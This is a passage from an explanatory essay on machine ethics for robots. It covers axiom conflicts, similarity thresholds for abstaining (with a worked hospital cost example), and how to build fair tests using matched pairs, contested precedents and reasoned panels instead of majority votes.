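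The reply also has a drawback in that somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Nearly everyone can accept "do not harm" because it leaves that question open. The program's verdict on talking back to teachers came from a link in its database that few people would think of as a moral decision.

Axioms can also conflict. A surgeon has a duty to cure a patient, which requires cutting him. Cutting harms him, so the program can deduce that the surgeon must cause harm, which another axiom forbids. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal moral dilemmas. A human could then decide, or a program like MoralDM could compare degrees of harm. In the longer term, people might remove the dilemma, as they did by inventing anaesthesia.

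The axioms therefore protect a robot from some bad lessons but don't resolve its dilemmas. Olson suggests that axioms might instead provide reasons for and against an action, and a human would make the final judgment. This would suit the surgeon, whose patient has a strong reason to accept the cut. But if other reasons can outweigh an axiom, hostile teachers can try to supply such reasons. A designer could limit the risk by keeping a few narrow bans absolute.

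### When the robot should not answer

A robot can avoid some mistakes by giving no verdict. Olson (2022) recommends that tests of machine ethics include "uncertain" as a possible answer. Otherwise a program that cannot prove an action permissible looks the same as one that has proved it wrong. Olson and Forbus left this option out of their 2023 analysis because the program had been taught about every act in the test. Their results therefore don't show whether the program would detect a question it could not answer.

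The simplest way to decide when the robot should abstain is to set a similarity threshold and let the robot answer only if the best precedent scores above it. The numbers below come from an invented example in which a hospital tests its robot at several thresholds, using 100 dilemmas whose answers the hospital already knows.

| Threshold | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers |
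|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 | 26 | 26% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 prevents nine wrong answers but also loses 21 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 5 points and leaving the question to a nurse costs 1. The total cost is then:

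- 5 × 26 + 0 = 130 with no threshold
- 5 × 14 + 20 = 90 at 0.7
- 5 × 5 + 50 = 75 at 0.8
- 5 × 1 + 80 = 85 at 0.9.

The best of these thresholds is 0.8. With a 10-point penalty for a wrong answer, the best would be 0.9, and with a 1-point penalty, the robot should answer everything.

A single accuracy figure would hide this trade-off. At a threshold of 0.9, the robot is 95% accurate if the hospital ignores unanswered questions, but only 19% accurate if it counts them as mistakes. At 0.8, the robot gets 45 questions right and 5 wrong. Another robot might also get 45 right but answer every question and get 55 wrong. The hospital needs to know both the coverage (the share of questions a robot answers) and the error rate among those answers.

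A similarity threshold works only as well as similarity predicts correctness. It helps most when no past case is close enough, and much less when the robot misses a disanalogy. For instance, the scan showing that the health pack could not save Adams barely lowered the similarity of the motorway case. If a hostile teacher copied a precedent from the robot's present situation, that precedent would score very highly. The robot should therefore also abstain if its closest precedents disagree, or if the verdict depends on a projected fact that it hasn't checked.

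Abstaining is useful only if the robot has a sensible next step. The hospital robot can call a nurse, but the medic may have nobody to call, so it needs a fallback, such as treating whichever soldier it reaches first.

### A fair test

*Matched pairs* would show whether a robot notices the facts that matter. The two dilemmas in each pair differ in one relevant fact, which reverses the verdict. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* examined programs trained to classify situations from Moral Stories, a collection of short stories about moral and immoral actions. The programs were originally 99.8% accurate. Changing as few as three to five words, in a way that also changed the correct label, reduced accuracy to as low as 51%. Adding words that merely hinted at a label reduced accuracy to 77%.

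When two dilemmas differ in a fact that changes the correct verdict, a robot should get credit for the pair only if it judges both correctly. A robot that ignores that fact will give the same answer to both, so it will get half the dilemmas right but none of the pairs. The test also needs pairs that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as who has a beard, where the verdict should stay the same. Blass and Forbus's story pairs all depended on a single moral principle. A fair test would vary many kinds of facts, and people outside the design team would write it.

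Some test dilemmas should come from domains that the precedents don't cover. If all the precedents are about hospitals, the test could include a flood rescue or a warehouse fire. The designers should finish their list of factors and general terms before they see these dilemmas, so that they can't tailor the list to them. The robot should also work from camera recordings or ordinary reports. Testers can then rerun the same dilemmas with accurate descriptions and use the difference in scores to measure how many errors come from perception.

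The case base should include *contested precedents*, on which reviewers disagreed, and some precedents with verdicts that the testers know to be wrong. Testers can then count how many bad precedents it takes to change the robot's answer. A few dilemmas should have no suitable precedent, so that the robot ought to abstain. Testers should also compare the results with those of simple policies, such as always doing nothing.

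The hardest part of testing for wrong verdicts is deciding which verdicts are correct. Majority opinion is a convenient but poor standard. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticise its use in Delphi, a language model that gives moral judgements. Delphi's developers asked three online workers to assess each example and took the majority view as correct. Talat and colleagues object that an average of people's opinions cannot replace ethics, which develops through debate and dissent from accepted views. When most people accepted slavery, a test based on majority opinion would have marked its opponents wrong.

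Some answers can be judged without a vote. If treatment cannot save Adams, a robot that treats him in order to save him has made a factual mistake. If the robot could have treated one of two soldiers but treated neither, everyone can agree that it failed. For other dilemmas, a panel could hear arguments on both sides and give reasons for its verdict, which could be that reasonable people disagree. The robot would pass if it gave a reason that was true of the case and that the panel accepted.

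Panels can be prejudiced too, but other people can challenge their written reasons. People also sometimes change their verdict on one story in a matched pair when they see the other. Panel members should therefore judge each story separately before they compare the two. If the comparison changes their minds, the testers should report the verdicts from before and after.
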